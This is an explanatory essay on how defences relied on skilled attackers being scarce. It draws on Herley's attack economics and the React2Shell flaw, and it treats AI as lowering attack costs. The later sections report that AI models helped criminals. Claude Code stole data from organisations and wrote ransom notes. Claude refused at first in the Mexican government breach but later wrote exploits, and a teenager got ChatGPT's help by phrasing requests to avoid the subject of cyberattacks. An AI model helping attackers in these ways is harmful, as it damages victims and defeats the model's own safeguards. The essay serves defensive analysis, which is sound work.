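# Which security practices relied on attackers being scarce and unskilled

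## Why most weak systems were never attacked

For most of the internet's history, few people had the skill, time and motive to attack any given machine. Many systems with serious flaws ran for years without trouble for that reason alone. AI models can now do a good part of an expert attacker's work, so it matters which defences were strong and which had never faced a serious attack.

In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Herley asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" The two billion people then online mostly got more good than harm from the internet, even though most users neglect basic precautions. If security were only as good as its weakest link, disasters would be routine. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, call the gap between potential and actual harm enormous, and explain it by the cost of attacking people in bulk. Manheim, in *Security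 Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, gives household examples, such as an email server with missing updates, an internet alarm clock and a child's toy drone. These are generally insecure, but it rarely matters because hardly anyone tries to attack them, so Manheim calls them "secure-by-apathy".

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. React, a free code library that many websites use to build their pages, had one in 2025. Some versions of React run partly on the web server, and they mishandled data from visitors' browsers. Anyone could, without a password, send a specially built request and then run any program they chose on the server. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported this on 29 November to Meta, the company where React began. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the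 standard severity scale.

A flaw is a *zero-day* until a fix exists, whether or not the maintainer knows about it. According to React's timeline (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the report on 30 November and the developers had a fix on 1 December. They then spent two days working with hosting companies and related projects before announcing anything, an agreed silence called an *embargo*. On 3 December they released the *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and publicly described the problem.

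Attackers saw that announcement at the same time as everyone else. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) dates the first real public exploit to about 30 hours after disclosure. A patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a case report from Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes what happened to one server that missed the patch. On the afternoon of 5 December, someone installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, attackers installed more miners, then backdoors (hidden ways back in), including tools reportedly used by two groups that security firms track. More than 100 internet addresses sent requests that looked like attempts on the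 same flaw, though the server's logs lacked the detail to confirm this. Finally, someone defaced the site with a notice in four languages telling the owner to install the patch. The owner learned of the break-in when a user of the site reported the notice.

React2Shell was easy to exploit and sat in popular software, but most flaws attract no attackers, as far as anyone can tell. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Newly attacked flaws rose 10% on the previous half-year while published flaws rose 45%, so the lower ratio does not mean that attackers did less. The ratio is rough because some of the 495 are older flaws, evidence of an attack often surfaces months late, and unnoticed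 attacks are never counted. But even if the true share were five times as high, more than nine in ten published flaws would still have gone unused.

### Who attacks, and what they want

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts attackers mainly by motive.

States want geopolitical advantage. They spy on governments, companies and individuals, try to sway public opinion, and sometimes gain access to another country's critical systems in case they later want to disrupt them. They are often the most capable attackers, with paid staff and long planning. Criminals want money, and their capabilities vary widely. The most capable are organised groups with their own planning and support functions. Many of these groups deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Less capable criminals buy their tools and services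 in illegal online markets.

Activists, or "hacktivists", attack for a cause, and thrill-seekers attack for the satisfaction of having done it. Both usually have less skill than states or organised criminals and rely on tools that are easy to get and run. "Script kiddies" is the old name for the least skilled attackers, who run attack programs that somebody else wrote. Disgruntled employees already have access and need little skill to abuse it.

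Incident counts are a poor guide to which attackers do the most damage. ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, attributes 57.3% of the incidents it recorded for 2025 to ideology, 29.3% to money and 5.9% to state espionage. The activists mostly flooded public websites with traffic until the sites stopped responding, which requires no vulnerability in the site. ENISA judges that the financially motivated incidents, ransomware above all, did the most short-term damage.

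The categories also overlap. States without a strong programme of their own can buy commercial tools, some states work with criminals, and state groups sometimes steal for money. Highly skilled attackers also use off-the-shelf tools when those suffice, partly because common tools make the culprit harder to identify. On the Japanese server, for example, JPCERT/CC could identify the tools but not what the people who left them wanted.

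### Three shortages

Very few skilled attackers would ever look at a small company with nothing unusual to steal. *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 essay from Irregular, a firm that tests the attacking abilities of AI models, calls the assumption behind that company's safety *attacker scarcity*. Sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets face serious pressure at once. Irregular's example is a 50-person company that sells software over the web. It runs little risk of an expert, targeted break-in because the people who could carry one out have more valuable targets, not because of its defences. Large enterprises benefit too. Few groups can sustain an operation against a hardened network, so defenders can plan for a finite number of serious attempts.

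Irregular's account covers shortages of skill and time. Willingness is also in short supply, because some people who could do great damage choose not to. Attacker scarcity is therefore a shortage of people who have the skill, the time and the motive together.

**Skill** is the most obvious of the three. Finding a new vulnerability and turning it into a reliable exploit takes specialist knowledge, much of it obscure. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek recalls elite exploit developers who had become experts in how computers draw fonts. Font code is complicated and handles data that an attacker can supply, so knowing how it worked helped them break into web browsers. Very few people are willing to learn this kind of detail. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that script kiddies couldn't exploit even a known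 vulnerability until a better programmer wrote the exploit for them.

Even experts had limited **time and attention**. To break into a chosen target, an attacker has to study the organisation, find and choose a way in, get through without setting off an alarm and then keep the access. Venture in Security (2026), an industry newsletter, argues that attackers therefore had to choose between studying a few targets closely and trying many superficially, and that one of the simplest reasons most weaknesses went unused is that nobody found them. Ptacek calls this protection "a scarcity of elite attention". Experts concentrated on browsers and phones because that was where the money and prestige were. Important parts of less exciting products were never tested even with a fuzzer, a standard tool that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it breaks.

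Attacks also depend on **willingness**, because some people who could attack hold back. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of practitioners, gives several reasons for this restraint. Criminals fear prosecution, and one ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate hit a children's hospital. States fear retaliation in kind, which one panellist called the "glass house" effect. Attackers who get caught may also lose the zero-day they used, because defenders will study and fix it.

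Restraint has probably mattered most for power, water and transport. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, Steve Newman argues that the lack of routine infrastructure failures owes more to potential attackers' restraint than to secure systems, and he calls the result a "cyberattack overhang". Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation, supports his argument. According to US agencies, it had broken into the networks of American ports and of energy and water systems to be ready for disruptive attacks. The intruders plainly had the skill and time to do real damage, so something else held them back.

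AI models can relieve the first two shortages directly. A model can supply expertise to someone who lacks it, and many copies can work through the dull targets that no expert would bother with. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of an attack used to need a skilled human operator, and that if AI can stand in for the operator, attackers can mount far more attacks. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes rare expertise becoming a commodity. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that frontier models help attackers find and use vulnerabilities much faster, in some cases cutting defenders' time to respond from days or weeks to hours, and that AI is lowering the barriers to entry for attackers.

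No model directly relieves the third shortage. Criminals with easy access to expertise still risk prison, and governments still risk a counterattack on their own power grids. Some practical obstacles also remain. Criminals still have to launder what they steal, and one of the Golden Gate Institute's panellists thought that state attackers had always had the technical means and were generally limited by intelligence about their targets. The change may therefore be smaller for states than for anyone else.

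An indirect effect may turn out to be larger, though. The people with the skill to wreck a hospital's network mostly had something to lose, while many others were resentful or reckless enough to try but had no idea how to begin. If a model gives that skill to the second group, the number of willing and able attackers grows even though nobody has become less cautious. The Golden Gate Institute raises this possibility for attackers with few resources and little fear of consequences, and notes that many small nations cannot match even today's criminal gangs.

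### A test for dependence on scarcity

A defence relied on the shortage of skilled attackers if it would stop working once every attacker could get expert help cheaply. Some of those attackers would be reckless, so a system that stays safe only because today's experts are cautious also relies on the shortage.

A strong encryption key protects data even against skilled attackers. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows 2^128 different keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Expert help cannot shorten that search much, because good encryption methods are already public and their safety depends entirely on the key.

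Encryption can withstand expert attackers if three conditions are met. The first is that the mathematics has to hold. Carlini's *Why I attack* gives a break in AES or RSA, two of the standard methods, as the most extreme example of a vulnerability that nobody could patch. Cryptographers have attacked both in public for decades, which is the best evidence that expert help alone does not break them. The second is that the key has to be strong. RSA keys need to be much longer than the 128 bits mentioned above, because there are quicker ways to attack them than trying every key. In the 1990s, US export rules limited some software to RSA keys of 512 bits or fewer, on the idea that the National Security Agency could break them and organisations with less computing power could not. Those keys were safe only while few attackers had enough computing power, and by the early 2010s about $100 of rented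 computing could break one. The third is that the program handling the key has to withstand attack. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained a bug that let strangers read parts of a computer's memory, which could include keys.

An owner who leaves a server unpatched but tells nobody about it, with no links to it and no search engine listing it, is counting on attackers not finding it, or not knowing what to do if they do. Hiding a server this way was unreliable long before AI, because the older and still common form of internet address allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. According to one Golden Gate Institute panellist, when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware groups scan the internet, attack whoever is vulnerable, and run out of victims within a couple of weeks.

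The second hope was more reasonable. If the server ran a rare program with a flaw that no one had studied, an attacker could find the machine with a scan but would have no way to exploit it. Expert help on call removes that obstacle, so the server fails the test.

Failing does not make a practice worthless, or foolish at the time. Leaving the toy drone alone was a sensible use of an afternoon. It means only that the protection came from the supply of attackers and can shrink as that supply grows. Five common practices need the same question put to them:

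- giving small and low-value targets little protection, because attackers expect to gain little from them;
- relying on obscure protocols and closed designs, including in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves and generators;
- leaving old code and little-used software without a security review;
- patching slowly, and deciding what to patch first by which flaws attackers have used before;
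- sizing alerts, reviews and emergency routines for a few human attackers working at human speed.

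## The economics of leaving targets alone

All five practices save effort by assuming that most possible attacks will never happen. Security economics researchers had good arguments for this assumption, nearly all of which depend on what an attack costs.

### More users than attackers

Attackers were too few for every internet user to have one of their own, as Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Two billion people were online at the time, so even two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would have left a thousand users for every attacker. The traditional textbook model therefore cannot describe everyone. It pairs one defender, Alice, with one attacker, Mallory, who tries every attack he knows until something works, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all.

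Most people therefore never meet a determined attacker. For criminals who want money, Herley starts from a simple condition on which attacks are worth making:

E{G} − C > 0

G is the gain from an attack, and E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures. C is the cost, which covers finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in. An attack can work perfectly in a demonstration and still cost more than it gains on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of getting into a bank account by knowing the name of the customer's dog. That may work now and then, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

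If the prize were infinitely valuable, or the attack cost nothing, the condition would rule out no attacks and Alice would again have to block them all. No prize is infinitely valuable. Herley, who calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", argues that it is never quite zero either, since otherwise spam would crowd out all other internet traffic and criminals would attack every profitable target as soon as it appeared.

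How an attack's cost grows with the number of targets matters as much as how high it is. In a *mass attack*, such as spam or a virus, doubling the number of targets N adds very little to the cost, so C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). In a *targeted attack*, the cost rises in proportion to N because each target needs separate effort. Most kinds of attack are targeted, since any attack that requires researching or talking to the victim counts. There are fewer kinds of mass attack, but they reach everyone, so Herley advises everyone to defend against them. He looks among targeted attacks for ones that people can safely ignore.

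Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares the economics of mass and targeted attacks. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, or about $8 per million emails. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent one hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach 386 people. That attacker would need to earn about $7.25 per person to break even, roughly 900,000 times what the spammer earned per email.

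Personal attention raises the success rate, but not by enough to close a gap of that size. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password) and 72% fell for a personalised one, a 4.5-fold improvement. For the spam campaign, personalising the emails would have paid only if it cost less than about two thousandths of a cent per message. A targeted attacker therefore had to find people worth far more than average and leave everyone else alone. This part of the argument is weaker now, because a language model can research a person and write to them for much less than an hour's wage, though probably not for two thousandths of a cent.

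### Finding the few who pay

The targeted attacker also has to work out who is worth the effort. A wealthy person is a profitable target only if they fall for the attack and the attacker can get the money out. The attacker cannot know this in advance and has to guess from visible signs such as an address, an employer or a job title.

Let d be the share of the population that would be profitable to attack, and let T be the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to make money. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a person who shows some sign is profitable:

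P(profitable | sign) = d × P(sign | profitable) / [d × P(sign | profitable) + (1 − d) × P(sign | unprofitable)]

If profitable people are rare, and still a small minority among those who show the sign, the second term in the bracket makes up nearly all of it. The chance is then close to d × P(sign | profitable) / P(sign | unprofitable). The attacker needs this to be at least T, which gives Herley's condition:

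P(sign | profitable) / P(sign | unprofitable) ≥ T/d

The sign must be at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones.

Take a million people of whom 100 are profitable, so d = 1/10,000, and suppose the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks. If all 100 profitable people show the sign, at most 1,900 others can show it, because 100 out of 2,000 is one in 20. Those 1,900 are about 0.19% of the other 999,900 people. The sign therefore has to be about 526 times as common among the profitable as among everyone else, close to the 500 given by the approximate formula. If attacks are cheap enough that one success in 2,000 is sufficient, 199,900 others can show the sign, about a fifth of everyone else, and the factor drops to about 5.

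Herley uses medical diagnosis to show how hard it is to reach a factor of 500. Mammograms flag about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of 14.5. Decisions to operate for appendicitis reach a ratio of 7.8. Doctors achieved these ratios after decades of effort, with millions of cases to learn from. Both ratios are far below 500 but above 5.

Rarity also makes good signs nearly worthless. Suppose that one person in 100 is profitable and that a certain sign makes someone 90% likely to be among them. Where only one in 100,000 is profitable, the same sign makes a person less than 1% likely to be. (Herley gives 0.09%, but that comes from using the approximation where it does not hold. The exact figure is about 0.9%.)

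The required success rate T falls as attempts get cheaper. If a success pays $2,000 and each attempt costs $100, one attempt in 20 must succeed to break even. At $1 an attempt, one in 2,000 is enough. These figures are illustrative.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out how many people such an attacker would go after. The attacker gives everyone a score and works down the list until the next person is no longer worth the cost. One version assumes bell-shaped scores that rank a random profitable person above a random unprofitable one 95% of the time. For the million people above, that version gives these results:

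| | $100 per attempt | $1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed (T) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Factor needed (T/d) | 500 | 5 |
| People attacked | about 64 | about 32,000 |
| Profitable targets among them, out of 100 | about 6 | about 68 |

With the cheaper attack, the attacker reaches about eleven times as many profitable targets, despite being no better at choosing them. The number of people attacked who would yield nothing grows much more, to tens of thousands, because trying them costs less than ruling them out. At 20 cents an attempt, the attacker would break even by attacking all one million people.

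Cheap attempts also make an attacker much less likely to run out of money before the first success. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker has $10,000, pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. This attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts, and the chance that they all fail is practically zero.

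Herley also explains how almost everyone could be vulnerable and almost no one attacked. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, each of which works on a different one in 10,000 people, so that everyone is vulnerable to one of them. If a success gains 20 times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker's scores rank people correctly 90% of the time, the most profitable strategy still reaches fewer than 1% of people, because each vulnerable group is too thinly spread to find. The attacker could learn to spot a group's members by studying past victims, but would have to find those victims first. Cheaper attempts weaken this protection too, because they make thinly spread groups worth searching for and even a failed attempt gives the attacker some information.

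Herley's Nigerian scammers dealt with the same problem by getting victims to select themselves. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation that takes a person's time. Most people recognise a letter about Nigerian millions as a scam, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. If a program could hold the conversations for almost nothing, the scammer would no longer need an implausible letter to put people off.

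### Why attackers kept using old exploits

Herley's papers are about whom to attack. A related question is when an attacker should bother to build a new exploit. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fact that mass attackers had used only a small part of the flaws available to them. Their explanation is that building an exploit takes a lot of skilled work up front, while keeping an old one running costs very little. A sensible attacker therefore does nothing new until the old exploit stops paying well enough. In their model, the best time to introduce a new exploit is:

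T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ_new − θ_old) × N]

Some letters have new meanings here:

- T* is the waiting time, counted from when the attacker starts using the old exploits.
- C is the one-off cost of building the new exploit.
- r is the revenue from each compromised machine.
- N is the total number of target machines.
- θ_old is the share of those machines open to the attacker's existing exploits before anyone patches, and θ_new is the share once the new exploit is added.
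- λ is the rate at which owners patch or otherwise protect their machines, so that a fraction e^(−λt) of the vulnerable ones remains after time t.
- δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar now.

The bracket can be read as a number of machines. C/r is how many machines must yield revenue before the attacker recovers the cost of the new exploit. The formula then subtracts the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach, scaled down by the factor δ/(λ + δ). The attacker therefore waits longer when the new exploit is expensive and less time when it opens up many new machines.

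Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to build, each machine brings in $1, and the new exploit reaches only machines that the old one could already reach. The ratio of cost to revenue per machine, C/r, is then 20,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.9. If the cost falls to $200, the logarithm falls to about 5.3. Because the wait is proportional to this logarithm, a 99% fall in cost shortens it by a little under half.

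The wait reaches zero when the bracket falls to 1. If the exploit opens up no new machines, this happens only when building it costs no more than one machine brings in. If it opens up a scaled-down number of 199 new machines, the wait is already zero at a cost of $200. Below that point the attacker has no reason to hold back, and the formula no longer applies because the logarithm would be negative or undefined. As the cost approaches zero, the model's attacker becomes the "all-powerful attacker" of the textbooks, who may use any flaw at any time. Herley's condition gives the same result when C = 0.

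Allodi and colleagues tested the model on two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises an attack. The software company Symantec had recorded them on more than a million computers over up to three years. The researchers paired earlier and later attacks on similar machines and checked whether the later one used the same flaw. The later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one until the two were about 800 days apart. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and they generally used only one exploit per version of a program.

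Internet Explorer 7 was an exception. Attackers used two similar flaws in it that had become public 98 days apart. The published exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is probably the study's most useful observation for judging what AI will do, because it shows attackers using an extra exploit when it was easy to make.

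The evidence for the model as a whole is weaker than two million records might suggest, because the main regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hit. Allodi and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that perhaps only a handful of people could write working exploits and they had no time to write more. They doubt it because many sellers were competing in the criminal markets. Which explanation is right makes little difference for attacker scarcity, because language models can ease the shortage whether skilled work was too expensive or too few people could do it.

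The data were collected in July 2013, before attackers could ask a language model for an exploit, so 800 days is not a safe estimate of how much time defenders have now. React2Shell had a public exploit after about 30 hours, although it was an easy flaw in popular software, the kind that attackers would take up first under the study's model.

Prices in a criminal market also suggest that cost held attackers back. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports prices from a well-guarded Russian market. Allodi lost access to it in 2013, after the police arrested a prominent member, and spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums to get back in. Exploits sold on their own cost about $2,970 per package on average. Kits that bundled several exploits with everything needed to deliver them rented for about $690 for three weeks. When the price of an exploit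 doubled, the odds that Symantec saw it in mass attacks roughly halved.

Taken literally, that rule means a hundredfold fall in price would raise the odds a hundredfold, but a sample of 38 packages cannot support that extrapolation. Older exploits were also cheaper, so the effect of price is hard to separate from the effect of age. Half of the exploits in the cheap kits that criminals rented were added more than nine months after the flaw became public.

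### Why little-used programs escaped

Most software has few users, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a very simple equation to explain why attackers seldom touched it:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − fixed cost

An attacker has to understand a program, find a flaw in it and build an exploit, and most of this work is the same whether the program has a thousand users or a million. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, because fewer people have tested it, but it is not a thousand times easier. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives this as the reason attackers focus on widely used systems, and predicts that AI agents will substantially reduce the work of attacking less widely used ones.

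An attacker breaks even when the number of victims equals the fixed cost divided by the profit per victim. At $1 per victim, a fixed cost of $20,000 requires 20,000 victims, and a fixed cost of $200 requires 200. If a program has 5,000 users, an attacker who hits all of them loses $15,000 at the higher cost but makes $4,800 at the lower one, even though the program and its users are the same.

An attacker will rarely reach every user. If only one in ten is reachable, the program needs 200,000 users in the first case and 2,000 in the second. A dollar per victim may also be too high. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, the attacker needs between about 110,000 and 200,000 machines to recover $20,000, and between about 1,100 and 2,000 to recover $200. Carlini and colleagues similarly estimate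 that an attacker with a fixed cost of $1,000 needs at least several thousand users to make any profit. The exact threshold is uncertain, but for any given profit per victim, it falls a hundredfold when the fixed cost does.

AI can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals using ordinary ransomware treat every victim alike because they don't have time to read each one's files. A language model can read them, and Carlini and colleagues tested this on a collection of old company emails. If criminals could make $10 per victim by learning what each person most wanted to keep private, an exploit that cost $200 would break even at only 20 victims.

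In 2025 they judged their own attacks too expensive "for now". They expected this to change soon, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. They also thought models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but that judgement is already out of date. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reported thousands of candidate vulnerabilities across the major operating systems and browsers.

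### Costs that AI may not cut

A candidate vulnerability needs more work before it becomes a working attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* distinguishes between a bug, a confirmed vulnerability, a demonstration and an *exploit chain*, which combines several flaws and techniques to gain control under real conditions. Models make it cheaper to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might break and build test cases, but a dependable exploit chain may still cost more than the computing time to run the model. A fall in fixed cost from $20,000 to $200 may therefore be realistic for a simple flaw in a neglected program, but much too optimistic for a hardened phone.

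Collecting money from victims is a separate expense from the exploit. Suppose access to each victim is worth $5 and collecting the money costs $4, which leaves the $1 of profit used above. If collecting costs $5, there is no profit, so no number of victims will pay back a $200 exploit, and even a free exploit would earn the attacker nothing.

Thieves who stole bank passwords, for example, also needed *money mules*. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so mules received the stolen money and sent it on in a form that nobody could reverse. Many mules did not know they were part of a fraud, and each could handle only one or two transfers before the bank noticed. According to Herley, the supply of mules limited this business, not the supply of passwords. Using a model to steal another million passwords would mostly have given thieves more passwords they could not use.

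Herley argues that mass attacks also turn stolen goods into a commodity, which lowers their price, as when large networks of infected computers make each one worth less. If AI lets many more people break in, the profit per victim will probably fall and the number of victims needed to break even will rise again. At 10 cents per victim instead of $1, the $200 exploit needs 2,000 victims. This limits how much criminals can earn, but the extra victims still have to clean up after the break-ins.

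Ransomware has already removed part of this obstacle. When Herley described the trouble with mules, ransomware was just one possible way to make money, and it worked best on people without good backups. It has since become one of the most popular. The victim pays the criminal directly, Bitcoin has made illicit payments easier, and, as Carlini and colleagues note, criminals can get ready-made tools for running the ransom. The difficulty of cashing out therefore still protects someone whose accounts are hard to turn into money, but it does much less to protect a small firm that cannot work without its files and has the money to pay.

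None of this arithmetic works well for attackers who do not want money. Herley's model and that of Carlini and colleagues cover only attackers who do. The work-averse model is a little broader because it can count admiration on hacker forums as revenue, but nobody knows how much that admiration is worth in dollars. Activists, spies and vandals also don't need to turn access into money. They may only want to get in or break something, so easier access helps them directly. Such attacks are common. ENISA attributed more than half of the incidents it recorded for 2025 to ideology.

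A victim's loss can be very different from the attacker's gain, even when the models estimate the gain correctly. Attackers once spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan wrote that he was fortunate, since they could have gone on to his bank account. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, because anyone who tried to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed.

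## How far AI has widened the pool of attackers

The number of people able to attack computers had already jumped once before AI, around the turn of the century, and most of the newcomers were not after money.

### Ready-made tools and the first worms

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told US senators that they could bring down the internet in half an hour. The claim was partly bravado, according to *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, but breaking into systems did take skill then. Script kiddies lacked that skill and ran other people's programs instead. As those programs spread and improved, the number of potential attackers grew.

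A worm copies itself from one computer to the next, so a single author can reach every vulnerable machine on the internet. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls a new one arriving every few months, among them Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Nimda, Blaster and Sasser. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked in security disconnected from the internet for a week because of a worm named SQL Slammer. Slammer infected practically every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but it did damage by flooding networks with scans for more victims. Tom Johansmeyer's estimates, which Healey considers the best, put the economic losses from these worms between 1999 and 2004 at over $250 billion in 2025 dollars. Very little of that loss became profit for anyone, because break-ins were still hard to turn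 into money.

Having few attackers did not protect anyone from worms, because one attacker was enough to release one. Worms became less of a problem after Microsoft, whose software many of them exploited, took 8,500 people off new Windows features and spent two months retraining staff in secure design. Companies also bought layered defences, and criminals and spies turned to quieter, more rewarding intrusions. Healey expects AI to bring back a period like the worm years, because defenders will again have far more known flaws than they can fix.

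### Skill and ability

Schneier describes the change as a widening gap between skill, which is what people know how to do, and ability, which is what they can get done with their tools. For most of history the two were the same. Computers separated them, and AI is now separating them faster, because a model can carry out an attack for someone who could not explain how the attack works.

Schneier thinks this also weakens restraint. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to the moral code they also learn during their long training. People who get the ability without the training are often outsiders who aren't bound by any profession's norms.

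The argument is plausible for medicine, where teachers watch students for years, but less convincing for hacking, which many people learn alone.

### What the people in known cases could already do

A teenager from Osaka is a poor example of ability without skill, though some accounts use him as one. He had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on the 17-year-old in December 2025 over an attack that January on the Kaikatsu Club chain of internet cafes. According to the police account in Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he allegedly took about 7.25 million sets of membership information with a program he had built and modified using ChatGPT, avoiding direct mention of cyberattacks in his requests. He admitted the charges and told investigators that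 finding vulnerabilities was fun.

Random Chaos' *AI lowers the bar*, a machine-written summary of a news article, nevertheless describes the first suspect as having "no technical background" and gives his motive as wanting Pokémon cards. The cards relate to a separate arrest, for allegedly buying them with someone else's credit card. In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old who denies parts of the allegations. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, he had taught himself to program from about the third grade and had once finished third in a cybersecurity competition.

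The program itself may have reached less experienced people through sharing, which is how script kiddies have always got their tools. Somebody posted it in a group chat, and the authorities believe others, including a boy then in sixth grade, may have taken part.

Teenage intruders are also common without AI. Miyagi Prefectural Police's leaflet on unauthorised access, *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025), gives national figures for 2024, when 72 suspects, or 27.8% of the total, were aged 14 to 19. Many of that year's cases involved only weak or badly kept passwords. AI may still let a teenager do more damage. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Saitama who used ChatGPT to help write a program that cancelled about 46,000 accounts at an anime streaming service.

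Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes another attacker who was not a beginner. In about a month, this criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands and write programs, to steal data from what Anthropic believes were at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped disguise malicious programs, read the victims' financial records to choose a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods and target priorities, and Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated. In this case, Claude mainly took the place of other team members.

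A better example of missing skill in the same report is a UK-based seller who offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults in the program without Claude. Anthropic also found North Korean workers who held programming jobs at Western companies but apparently could not write basic code without help. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic judged these people's skills largely from how they used Claude, and a person who delegates everything to a model can look less skilled than they are. Still, someone who could already write ransomware would have had little reason to ask for help with every part of it.

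Investigators have better evidence for the breach of the Mexican government, because the attacker left records. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that a single operator compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Records from the attacker's servers show 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands run by AI over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so the operator was working steadily alongside the model. Claude refused at first but later wrote exploits and mapped the networks, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and produced further tasks for Claude.

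Nobody has publicly identified the operator, so it is unclear how much they knew beforehand. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group rather than one person. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that investigated the breach, said 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal (2026). Dataconomy reported that the state of Jalisco and the national electoral institute both denied a breach. Gambit had a reason to seek publicity because it had just announced $61 million in funding, but Anthropic investigated its claims and banned the accounts involved.

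These cases are not a fair sample. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, never through the victims' own defences. The sample therefore misses careful attackers who run a model on their own machines. It probably also includes too many careless ones, such as the operators whom Unit 42, a security company's research team, followed in Mexico and Brazil in 2026. In the Brazilian campaign, the operators tried nine versions of one tool within two hours. A model had helped them past technical obstacles, but in both campaigns they still left their own servers open to researchers.

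### People with and without a model

Controlled trials avoid the problem of seeing only the attackers who get caught. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from first access to final goal. Half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

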